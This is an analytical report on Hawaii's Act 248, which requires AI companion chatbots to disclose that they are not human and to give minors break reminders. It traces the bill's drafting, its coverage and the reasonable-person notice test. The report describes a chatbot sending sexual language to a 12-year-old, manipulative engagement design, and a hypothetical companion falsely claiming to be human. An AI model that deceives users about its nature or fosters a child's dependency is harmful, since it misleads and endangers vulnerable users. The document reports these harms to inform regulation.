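# AI disclosure and break reminders under Hawaii's Act 248

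## The law and the concerns behind it

Hawaii's Act 248 regulates AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting personal relationship with their users. Its official title is the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act. Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July 2026, and it took effect the same day.

Companies such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi offer companion apps, in which a user chats with a character that plays a friend, a romantic partner or a confidant. The software draws on what the user has told it before. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way, although they were not built as companions. The Act's definition is narrower than everyday usage and covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three listed things.

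The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) places two disclosure duties on the operator, the person who develops an AI companion and makes it available to the public. First, if a reasonable person interacting with the companion would be led to think it is human, the operator must issue a clear and conspicuous notice that it is AI and not human. Second, an operator that knows, or is reasonably certain, that it is dealing with a minor (someone under eighteen) must tell that user clearly and conspicuously that they are interacting with AI. It must do this with either a permanent on-screen label or both a notice at the start of each session and a message at least once an hour during a continuous conversation. The hourly message must remind the user to take a break and that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human.

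The law therefore does not require break reminders for adults, and it requires them for minors only if the operator has not chosen the label. Public summaries often describe the law more broadly. For instance, in the Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi's *Governor Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protections* (2026), Representative Trish La Chica spoke of "requiring AI companions to identify themselves as non-human" without mentioning the condition attached.

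The Act's other duties mostly concern conduct. Operators must adopt a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, measure that risk with evidence-based methods, and never present a companion as professional mental health care. They must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from passing for human during a crisis or encouraging violence. For known minors, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and provide screen-time tools for the user and the parents. They must not give these users rewards at unpredictable intervals or let the companion discourage them from leaving. From 1 January 2028, operators must report each year to the state's behavioral health administration on crisis referrals and protocols.

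### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of AI companion use among American teenagers run from about one in eight to nearly three in four, largely because pollsters ask about different things. The high figure comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a 2025 survey by the children's media charity Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and over half did so at least a few times a month. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey asked 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 about "digital friends or characters" they could talk with at any time, a category that included ChatGPT and Claude as well as purpose-built apps. About a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which is closer to what worried Hawaii's legislators.

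In a Pew Research Center survey of US teenagers in autumn 2025, 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had tried a chatbot or companion of this kind. Even among 9-year-olds the share was above a third, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most children in that research said they used chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, but a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% said they had an AI companion. About 93% of those with a companion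 also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Both figures come from a 404 Media article quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

Estimates for adults vary just as widely. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", a broad category that, according to Newsday, included people who used a chatbot for entertainment or relationship advice.

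These surveys show that many children talk with chatbots about personal matters. They do not measure how many people in Hawaii use a product that the Act covers, because all of them are national or international and none of their categories matches the Act's.

### What worried legislators

The law's immediate cause was one family's complaint. On 14 January 2026 Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, who chairs the Senate's consumer protection committee, held a briefing at the State Capitol and released transcripts of conversations between a 12-year-old Hawaii girl and fictional AI characters. Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026) described a pattern of "romantically suggestive grooming" and reported that the girl had said she was an adult when she registered. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for children interacting with AI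 chatbots* (2026) reported that the chatbot, on Character.AI, kept using sexual and violent language even though she told it she was a child. Keohokalole blamed the business model, arguing that companies build companions to keep users on the app as long as possible and earn money from their attention.

The Act's findings set out the worry more generally. The Hawaii State Legislature listed five concerns about minors:

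- systems that simulate human emotions, companionship or emotional dependency in ways that may confuse or harm them;
- manipulative design meant to lengthen use, such as gamification, emotional reinforcement and simulated attachment;
- reliance on AI for emotional support, mental health guidance or help in a crisis, beyond what the systems can do;
- the risk that a minor will believe the software is a human being or "a sentient entity";
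- exposure to sexualized content, grooming and encouragement of self-harm.

The two notice duties address only some of these concerns. The notice that a companion is AI addresses part of the fourth. It has to state only that the companion is not human, so a user may still believe that the software has feelings. The break reminder addresses the second. Neither does much about dependency in someone who already knows they are talking to software. The State Council on Mental Health, which supported the bill, observed in its written testimony (in the packet for 24 March that opens with Hayashi, 2026) that a young person may understand at first that a chatbot is a machine, yet find the distinction less meaningful as suicidal thoughts worsen. The Council still regarded clear disclosure as an important safeguard, particularly for the young.

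The findings cite reporting, academic research and investigations without naming any. The only case they name is about social media. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Witnesses gave more specific evidence about chatbots. The Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, cited a Florida mother's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties settled in January 2026. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit, cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The settlement did not establish what caused the death, and signs of attachment do not by themselves show harm, but legislators had more evidence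 than the findings suggest.

Legislators wanted to avoid making companies collect identity documents to verify age, which helps explain why an operator's duties to minors depend on what it already knows.

### From bill to Act

An earlier Hawaii bill, La Chica's House Bill 639, would have required businesses to disclose their use of AI in commercial transactions, but it failed in the previous session. At the January briefing, legislators were advised to look instead to California's Senate Bill 243, a companion chatbot law that had taken effect at the start of the year. By May, Hawaii's measure was one of at least six similar state laws from 2025 and 2026, according to *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI* (Fukumoto, 2026).

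Keohokalole and seven other Democratic senators sponsored Senate Bill 3001 (BillTrack50, 2026), which was introduced on 23 January. Two Senate committees held the first hearing on 10 February. Their report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), noted a concern from testimony that courts might see the bill as an attempt to regulate speech. The Senate passed the bill 25 to 0 on 10 March. The House passed its own version on 14 April with no votes against, though three members recorded reservations. Two days later, the Senate rejected the House's changes, which sent the bill to a conference committee, where negotiators from both chambers agree on a common text. Both chambers approved the result on 6 May, again with no votes against, according to the history in Digital Democracy's *SB 3001* (2026).

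The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that the conference committee narrowed the subject from "conversational artificial intelligence services" to AI companions, replaced a three-hour interval for minors with the earlier hourly one, and added the findings. The committee also made the Act effective on approval. Earlier drafts had placeholder effective dates as late as the year 3000, and one would have delayed the operative provisions until July 2027. Operators had just under ten weeks between the final vote and the day their duties began.

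Few witnesses objected to disclosure itself. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, opposed the bill, but Bos (2026), in the association's *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, called AI disclosure and crisis protocols "thoughtful policy concepts" and instead criticized data-privacy rules, reporting and penalties. The House committee that heard this testimony on 18 March removed requirements on collecting and using personal data (Hawaii State Legislature, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26*, 2026). Google supported the bill throughout. Some supporters wanted stronger restrictions. Keith Hayashi, the state superintendent of education, favored legislation to keep companion-style AI away from students under 18 altogether.

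The sharpest criticism came from people who wanted a stronger law. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a student-led group, told the House consumer protection committee on 24 March that users can easily ignore disclosures and that the bill did not address the design features that create dependency. He also suspected technology companies of promoting similar weak bills in six states, because the texts resembled one another. For the 1 April hearing, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) lists the Alliance among the commenters, while Digital Democracy lists it as a supporter.

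The table gives the positions of organizations and agencies at the four main hearings, leaving out individuals.

| Hearing (2026) | In support | Opposed | Commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February, Senate | Department of Education, Department of Health, Google | Aidgentic LLC | Attorney General, Office of Consumer Protection |
| 18 March, House | Imua Alliance, Transparency Coalition, State Council on Mental Health, Department of Education, Office of Wellness and Resilience, State Health Planning and Development Agency | NetChoice | Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, Young People's Alliance, TechNet, CTIA |
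| 24 March, House | The six supporters of 18 March, Google | Young People's Alliance (unless amended) | Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, TechNet |
| 1 April, House | The six supporters of 18 March, Google, Aloha Independent Living Hawaii | Computer & Communications Industry Association, Entertainment Software Association | Attorney General, Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, Young People's Alliance, Charter Communications, CTIA |

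### The rival bill, HB 1782

Tobin preferred House Bill 1782, which La Chica sponsored and the House took up on 22 January, a day before SB 3001 appeared. Its last version, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), went well beyond notices. If a provider knew or was reasonably certain that a user was a minor, the bill would have barred it from knowingly letting a chatbot give the impression that it was capable of a romantic relationship with the user, or that it had emotions, consciousness or an attachment of its own. Providers would have had to use age assurance (a method of establishing whether a user is a minor), publish a plan for protecting minors and, before launching a new or substantially changed service, send summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Consumer Protection. The maximum penalty would have been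 $15,000 per violation per day.

It was weaker on some points. Its notice to minors came every three hours and didn't include a reminder to take a break, and a provider could escape liability by showing documented good-faith efforts to comply. The bill as introduced let injured people sue, but the last Senate version ruled that out.

HB 1782 had wide support, including from Common Sense Media, the state teachers' association and Public Citizen. NetChoice, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. Both chambers passed the bill, but in different forms. The Senate approved its version 25 to 0 on 14 April, the House disagreed with the changes on 16 April, and the House named its negotiators on 22 April. Digital Democracy's history of the bill ends on 23 April and lists no Senate negotiators. The bill did not become law.

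Parts of HB 1782 survived in SB 3001. The five concerns in the Act's findings follow HB 1782 almost word for word, and the conference added a rule against companions discouraging minors from leaving, which HB 1782 had in a narrower form. The conference also deleted the limits on romantic claims and manipulative techniques that the House had written into its version of SB 3001. As a result, Act 248 has no rule against a companion telling a child that it loves them, though it does restrict sexual content for known minors. To address that kind of attachment, the Act relies heavily on telling the child that the companion is a machine.

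## Which products, companies and users are covered

Act 248's duties depend on the definitions of an AI companion, an operator and a user. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill that became the Act, defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

- retaining information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and encourage continued engagement;
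- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply; and
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The system may use artificial intelligence, generative AI or "emotional recognition algorithms", and the definition does not limit it to text or screens.

The word "and" joins the three items, so on an ordinary reading a system must do all of them to be covered. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and will discuss a user's divorce for hours, but never asks an unprompted question about feelings, would fall outside the Act.

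An unusual Hawaii rule dating to 1869 complicates this reading. Under section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the words "or" and "and" each have "the meaning of the other or of both". Courts have not applied the rule uniformly. The section's case notes list one decision that treated "and" as joining its items and another that found the word "not necessarily decisive". The Hawaii Legislature's bill *Relating to Construction of Laws* (2013) would have given both words their dictionary meanings, but section 1-18 still has its old wording.

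The definition is still better read as requiring all three parts. Each part alone describes ordinary software (an online shop also retains preferences to keep customers engaged), and they describe something like a relationship only when combined. But the drafters did not write "all of the following", though they did write "both" in the provision on notices for minors. A state lawyer could therefore use section 1-18 against a product that does two of the three things and plainly simulates a relationship. An operator that removes the emotional questions from an otherwise complete companion has a good but uncertain argument that the product is not covered.

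### Six kinds of product

The table applies the three-part reading to common types of product. Individual products vary.

| Product | Remembers the user | Asks unprompted emotional questions | Sustains personal dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Role-play character service | Often | Depends on the character | Often | Covered where characters act as lasting friends or partners; otherwise uncertain |
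| General-purpose assistant with memory | Yes | Sometimes | If the user begins it | Uncertain |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Often | Depends on the design | Often | Uncertain |
| Customer-service bot | Orders and complaints | No | No | Not covered |
| Talking toy | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Often | Covered if it does all three |

Act 248 clearly covers companion apps but not customer-service bots, which are excluded only because they do not meet its test for coverage. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that Hawaii's law was the only one of the twelve without an exception for business chatbots or other narrow functions. A company therefore has no such exemption if its sales or coaching bot has a warm personality, remembers customers and regularly asks how they feel.

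Most of the uncertain results depend on what "designed to" means. The phrase could refer to the company's purpose, which advertising and internal documents would help to prove, or to what the company built the product to do, regardless of what it hoped for. The three listed behaviors favor the second reading because an outsider can observe them. On either reading, a user who treats a tool as a friend does not change how the company designed it.

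General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify. An assistant that answers a sad message with "How are you coping?" has asked an emotional question, but arguably as part of a direct response to the user. An assistant that opens a new conversation with the same question, based on its memory of the last one, comes much closer to meeting the definition.

Nahelani Parsons testified for Google at the Senate hearing on 10 February that the company had built Gemini with safeguards against claiming to be sentient or imitating a human relationship. The statement is in the packet of testimony that opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). It supports an argument that Gemini is not an AI companion, but it is Google's own account, and Parsons gave it while describing protections for users under 18.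 The same argument would be much harder to make for an assistant with a separate mode that plays a girlfriend or a confidant, at least for that mode.

Some evidence suggests that the act may cover chatbots inside social networks. In testimony included in the 24 March packet that opens with Hayashi, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said that Snapchat pins its My AI chatbot to the top of every teenager's chat list, that My AI remembers conversations across sessions and that children treat it like a friend. Tobin added that companies market such tools as replacements for friends. If so, My AI meets the memory requirement and the marketing is evidence of design. The testimony did not establish that My AI asks about feelings unprompted.

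One role-play service may host both a devoted boyfriend and a wizard who runs a fantasy game, and the Act does not settle whether the "system" is the whole service or the individual character. An operator that treats each character separately must decide which ones need the notices, including new ones as people create them, so applying the notices to the whole service is simpler and safer. In early 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that both Character.AI and Meta had banned minors from their AI chatbots. Such a ban does not take a role-play service outside the Act. The operator may still owe adults a notice, and its duties to minors apply to any child who gets past the ban once it knows the child's age.

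A talking toy can meet the definition as easily as an app can. A toy that remembers a child's name and interests, asks whether the child is sad today and chats about school meets all three parts of the definition. It is less clear whether the child counts as a user.

### How the definition changed

Until the conference committee rewrote it, the bill regulated a much wider class of products. The version introduced on 23 January, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning publicly accessible software that primarily simulates human conversation. The software did not have to simulate a relationship. The bill then excluded six groups:

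- tools for developers or researchers;
- features inside other software that was not itself a conversational service;
- bots that deal with a narrow topic;
- products marketed to businesses;
- voice assistants on consumer devices;
- tools that a business uses only internally.

The exclusion for features inside other software became the main point of dispute over coverage. It was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, which expressly included systems "integrated into" a social media platform or another application, so a chatbot inside Snapchat seemed to be both included and excluded.

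Google asked the Senate to remove the wording that included integrated systems. Parsons said the bill should not cover products such as Google Maps, which uses generative AI to help people discover places, and Google Docs, where Gemini can summarize a long document. The text that Tobin quoted to the House committee on 24 March omitted that wording but kept all six exclusions, which resolved the contradiction between the two in favor of companies that build chatbots into larger products.

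Two groups objected at that hearing. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition said the definition would exempt Google Gemini and Meta AI, both of which had featured in well-publicized cases of harm. His claim was too broad for Gemini, which is also available as a separate app, but it was a fair criticism of how the bill treated embedded versions. Tobin made the same argument about My AI and Meta AI, and asked why features that children treat as friends should have "special privileges" under a bill about AI companions.

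Their objection succeeded. The last House draft, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had none of the six exclusions. It would have covered almost any public chatbot, including a general-purpose assistant and, on its face, an airline's customer-service bot.

The conference committee then replaced "conversational artificial intelligence service" with "AI companion" throughout. The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report lists the new term and definition but does not explain the choice. As the two groups wanted, a chatbot is no longer exempt because it is built into another app, but it must now meet a much narrower definition to be covered. Google's examples fall outside the Act because neither a map nor a document summary simulates a relationship. It is now uncertain whether the Act covers Meta AI and My AI, which the last House draft would have covered.

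### Who is an operator

An operator is a person who "develops and makes available" an AI companion to the public. The Act sets no minimum for users or revenue, and the definition does not require the operator to be based in Hawaii.

The first draft and the last House draft both used "develops or makes available". The change from that wording matters when one firm offers another firm's companion. It doesn't affect a start-up that builds and publishes its own companion app, since the start-up does both.

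Suppose a vendor builds a complete companion and licenses it to a telephone company, which offers it to customers under its own brand. With "or", both firms would have been operators. With "and", neither is an operator on a strict reading, because the vendor only developed the product and the telephone company only makes it available, so no one owes the customers a notice.

The facts of a particular case may close this gap. If the telephone company writes the companion's personality and decides what it remembers, the company has arguably helped develop the companion. If the vendor runs the service on its own servers and deals with customers directly, it has arguably made the companion available to the public.

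There are also signs that legislators did not intend the gap. The conference report lists sixteen specific amendments, and this change is not among them. It could only fall under the seventeenth item, "technical, nonsubstantive amendments", which would mean the committee did not think it had changed who was covered. The Act also says that a mobile app store or search engine that "merely provides access" to a companion is not an operator for that reason alone. A store that merely provides access has developed nothing, so it would hardly need this exclusion if the "and" in the definition were read literally. Section 1-18 would let a court read "and" as "or".

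The enacted wording is plain, however, and a similar Colorado bill also applied to a person who "develops and makes available" a service, according to the summary in LegiList's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The strict reading may well prevail, but a firm that rebrands a companion takes a risk by relying on it. The two firms can avoid the problem by agreeing in their contract which of them will show the notices.

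The exclusion for stores and search engines covers only the business of providing access. Google does not become an operator by listing Replika in its app store, but it would be the operator of any AI companion it built and released itself.

### Model developers and small firms

Many companion apps run on a large language model that another company trained. Under subsection (g), the model's developer is not liable for a violation by a system that a third party developed to provide an AI companion. If a start-up builds a companion on one of OpenAI's models and fails to show a required notice, the Act holds the start-up liable, not OpenAI. The exemption covers only third-party systems, so a company that builds a companion on its own model can still be liable for that product. It does not affect liability under other laws.

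Aidgentic, an agency that helps small and midsize businesses adopt AI, objected to this. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, argued in testimony on 10 February that the safeguards against harmful output are part of the underlying model and that a small firm building on it cannot guarantee what the model will produce. Kubo compared the bill to holding a website builder liable for a flaw in the web browser, and warned that it could force local firms to close or relocate.

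The argument is weak for the two notice duties. The operator controls the application that displays the label, the opening notice and the hourly message, and none of these depends on what the model generates. The argument is stronger for the rules on a companion's outputs, though most of those require only "reasonable measures". One rule says, without that qualification, that an operator must not allow a companion to generate outputs that discourage a known minor from leaving, so a small firm could breach it through an unexpected reply from the model.

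Legislators kept the substance of the liability shield from the first draft to the Act, so Aidgentic did not get the transfer of liability it wanted. The narrower definition probably helps firms like Aidgentic more than an amendment to the shield would have, because an agency that automates bookings or invoices for local businesses does not offer an AI companion.

### Users, guests and shared accounts

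A user is anyone who "has or generates an account or profile" for an AI companion. The bill's first draft also counted guests and people with temporary accounts. Google asked the Senate to remove them, arguing that operators could meet the bill's requirements only if a user was logged in. The last House draft no longer included guests, and the conference committee did not add them back.

Google's reasoning applies to some of the duties better than others. An operator can hardly offer account settings to someone without an account, and it will usually know less about a guest's age, but it can show a label or an opening notice to anyone who opens the app. Under the change, a child who uses a companion as a guest has no right to the notices for minors, even if the child types "I am 11" in the first message.

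An operator owes the general notice when a "reasonable person interacting with an AI companion" would believe the companion is human. This test does not use the word "user", but the duties to minors apply when the operator knows or is reasonably certain that a "user" is a minor. The natural reading is that guests count for the general notice but not for the notices to minors.

The drafting history supports this. The last House draft's rule on crisis conversations referred to a "person" seeking help. The conference committee changed "person" to "user" in that rule but did not change the wording of the general notice.

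It is less clear whether the Act covers a service with no accounts. An AI companion must simulate a relationship "with a user", and if nobody has an account or profile, the service arguably has no users and so is not an AI companion. The answer may depend on the word "profile", which the Act does not define. If software remembers a person's name, habits and worries, that record could reasonably be called a profile, even if the person never signed up. Since every AI companion must retain such information, a broad reading of "profile" would exclude few services.

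The same word affects whether a child counts as a user. If a parent registers a talking toy and creates a profile for a named child, the child probably "has" a profile and is a user. If the parent's account is the only one and the toy keeps no separate record of the child, the company can argue that its only user is an adult. The child may then have no right to the notices for minors, even though the toy was made for children.

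### Google and similar bills in other states

Tobin suspected that technology companies were promoting similar bills in six states, drawing on Transformer's March 2026 news report *Six states, one playbook*. The report compared Hawaii's bill with bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but their terms were more favorable to companies. They limited who could sue and when the extra rules for children applied. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service.

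The Hawaii, Colorado and Arizona bills are worded similarly enough to suggest a common source. Colorado's bill, as introduced, excluded a feature within other software in almost exactly the words of Hawaii's first draft. Arizona's *House Bill 2311* (2026) defined an account holder as an individual who "has, or opens, an account or profile", much like Hawaii's definition of a user. But the similarity doesn't show who wrote the wording. Legislators often copy from one another, and they had many bills to draw on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

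Google openly supported three of the six bills, those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Google manager Collin Larson told Arizona legislators that the company already used all the safeguards in the bill, according to News From The States. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311* records that the bill was later vetoed.

Accounts differ on Google's part in drafting the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that industry lobbyists supply full bill texts and use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill and said Google works with legislators one provision at a time. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions, and the evidence does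 not show who wrote Hawaii's first draft.

Google's influence on later drafts is easier to trace because its requests are in the public testimony. On 24 March it proposed that operators provide tools for minors and their parents "to manage the account holder's screen time and account settings". The Act requires such tools in the same words, except that "user's" replaces "account holder's". Legislators also removed the references to guests and integrated systems, as Google had asked. But they refused its request for a year to prepare, kept the clause that makes every violation an unfair or deceptive practice, and eventually rejected the three-hour interval it wanted for notices to minors.

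## The notice owed when a companion could pass for human

Under the Hawaii Legislature's final text of Act 248, subsection (a) requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notification that the companion "is artificial intelligence and not human" if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Apart from the name of the product, the wording is the same as in the first draft.

The condition concerns a hypothetical person, so the state does not have to find a user who was fooled or show that the operator meant to fool anyone. The notice must convey both that the companion is AI and that it is not human. A small badge reading "AI" only implies the second fact, so an operator is safer stating both. Subsection (a) does not say who must receive the notice, but the only sensible reading is the person in the conversation.

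Subsection (a) does not specify the notice's frequency, wording, placement or timing. The next subsection does set times for known minors, unless the operator uses a permanent label. Another Hawaii law, House Bill 1511, does specify format. It targets misleading unsolicited mail and email and requires a disclaimer in boldface 14-point type, according to The WBK Firm's *State Regulatory Developments*.

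Other states differ on timing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that New York requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. Utah requires one before a person accesses the chatbot's features or when a user asks whether AI is in use. Maine sets no frequency, and California makes its general notice conditional, much as Hawaii does.

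A Hawaii operator has to infer the notice's timing from its purpose. The notice exists to correct the false belief that the companion is human, so it should appear before that belief takes hold, and again if the product later does something likely to revive it.

### What a reasonable person would believe

The Act does not define a reasonable person, but consumer law has a well-developed standard. Every breach of the Act is an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful*. That section directs courts and the state's Office of Consumer Protection to give "due consideration" to the rules and decisions of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Strictly, this instruction applies only to interpreting section 480-2, but a Hawaii court would have little reason to look elsewhere for a definition of a reasonable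 person.

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their choices. The Supreme Court of Hawai'i adopted essentially this test in *Courbat v. Dahana Ranch, Inc* (2006), a case about two tourists who paid for a horseback tour months in advance and learned only on arrival that they had to sign a liability waiver. The court called the test objective and held that whoever decides the facts at trial should ordinarily apply it, unless the evidence supports only one conclusion. An operator that thinks no reasonable person would take its companion for a human may therefore have to go to trial to establish that.

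The standard excludes silly mistakes. The FTC quoted an earlier ruling that a seller is not liable just because a few people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a belief can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. Under federal policy, misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Under that approach, a companion marketed to isolated retirees would be more likely to require the notice than the same software sold to programmers. An operator could object that subsection (a) refers only to "a reasonable person", but this objection looks weak because the Hawaii State Legislature's conference report justified the law partly by the higher risk that AI "that mimics human empathy" will deceive vulnerable groups.

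The test probably applies to the product as a whole, not to each exchange. The FTC examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", which for a companion would mean the combined impression of the advertising, the screens and the conversation. The Act's wording supports this reading, because subsection (a) concerns a person interacting with a companion, which the Act defines as a system. The Act's rule on crisis conversations instead concerns "any representation or statement" that would mislead, so the drafters evidently knew how to write a test for individual statements when they wanted one.

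One odd reply should therefore not trigger the notice. But a single exchange can be enough to trigger it if it comes first or outweighs everything else. The FTC warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, that a pro forma disclaimer may not correct a misleading message, and that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

### Four examples

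If an app's store page, name and sign-up screen all describe an AI friend, anyone who installs it knows it is an AI, and a warm conversation would not lead a reasonable person to think otherwise. The operator probably owes no notice under subsection (a). That could change if the app mentioned AI only in its terms of service.

Suppose a character on the same app tells the user that she is a real woman typing from Hilo. If the user invented the character or picked her from a menu of fictional roles, a reasonable person would take the line as part of the story. But the user might instead step out of the story and sincerely ask whether a person is there, and the companion might answer that the company employs staff to chat. That specific answer contradicts the app's general labeling, and a court could well find that the operator owes a notice. Subsection (a) requires the operator to correct the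 false answer but does not forbid it.

A realistic voice call has no visual cues to show that the speaker is artificial. A user who starts the call inside a plainly labeled app knows the voice is artificial. But if the companion calls from an ordinary number, or a relative picks up, the listener has only the voice to judge by. The operator should then assume it owes the notice from the first seconds of the call.

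The case for a notice is strongest when people meet a companion through a social network, where they expect other accounts to belong to humans. That expectation makes a companion easier to mistake for a human when it has a human name and photograph and sends the first message. Someone who replies straight from the message list does not see a disclosure on its profile page. Subsection (a) still applies only if the chatbot counts as an AI companion.

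### Why a well-labeled product may owe no notice

Subsection (a) is partly circular. The operator owes a notice only if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human, and ordinary labeling can prevent that belief. The operator of a well-labeled product may therefore owe no separate notice. If the operator relied on this and removed the labels, the belief would become reasonable and the operator would owe the notice.

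A court could avoid this circularity by ignoring the labels and considering only whether the conversation could pass for human. Current language models are fluent enough that nearly every AI companion would then need the notice, making the condition almost redundant. That reading does not fit the text well, because someone who uses a companion also sees its labels.

The circularity matters less in practice than in theory, because labeling that prevents the belief that a companion is human will often satisfy the notice duty too. But that labeling can take any form, including a product name or a robot avatar, while an operator that owes the notice must give an actual notification that is clear and conspicuous. An operator that relies on ordinary labeling also risks a judge or jury later disagreeing about its effect, and the Act has no defense for a reasonable mistake.

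### Should the notice be conditional?

The condition made more sense in the bill's earlier versions, which covered a much wider range of chatbots. Bos, testifying for NetChoice, complained that the definition could reach tutoring tools, medical triage assistants and accessibility tools. Few people mistake such products for a person, so a conditional notice places little burden on them. The condition also ties the duty to deception, a harm that consumer law already recognizes, which may help the state defend the notice if a company challenges it on free-speech grounds. Telling people what they already know could teach them to ignore notices, and the condition avoids this.

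The case for requiring notice only when a person could mistake the AI for a human became much weaker when the conference committee narrowed the Act to AI companions. These products simulate a human-like relationship by design, so confusion is more likely, and a fixed line of text is easy to add. An unconditional rule would also keep the state and the operator from having to argue over what a hypothetical person would believe. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that disclosure standards give developers tangible obligations to build to, and a condition removes some of that certainty.

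An unconditional notice would also reach people the reasonable-person test leaves out. Someone who is confused, ill or unusually trusting may mistake even a clearly labeled companion for a human. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organization, testified that many disabled residents rely on conversational AI for communication and cognitive support.

Several supporters seem to have thought the bill already required a notice in every case. The state's Office of Wellness and Resilience, for example, listed "mandatory disclosure when users interact with AI" among the bill's provisions in the packet of testimony for 1 April that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

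The case for an unconditional notice is stronger for AI companions, if such notices help at all. The legislature accepted an unconditional notice for known minors.

### What "clear and conspicuous" means

The Act does not define "clear and conspicuous", but a Hawaii law on automatically renewing subscriptions defines "clearly and conspicuously". *Automatic renewal clauses and continuous service clauses*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, requires text to be larger than the text around it, contrast with it in type, font or color, or be set off by symbols or other marks. A spoken disclosure needs a volume and cadence "sufficient to be readily audible and understandable". The definition formally applies only to that section, and it suits apps poorly because large type on a page that nobody opens would seem to meet it.

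The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) require online disclosures to be unavoidable. In one example, a disclosure fails because an influencer's post shows the endorsement but hides the disclosure behind a link labeled "more". By the same reasoning, a notice in a help page or settings menu would fail if people can chat without seeing it. The guides also require a disclosure to be in the same language as the advertisement, so a companion that chats in Japanese should give its notice in Japanese.

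The notice should take the same form as the conversation. A court order that the FTC obtained against Consumer Health Benefits Association defined a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss" and that ordinary consumers can easily understand. If a communication is only visual or only audible, the disclosure must use the same means. If an endorsement is both visual and audible, the disclosure should be too, according to the law firm Manatt's *An In-Depth Look at the FTC's Updates to the Endorsement Guides*. For a companion, this suggests written notices in text chat, spoken notices on voice calls, and both for a talking video avatar.

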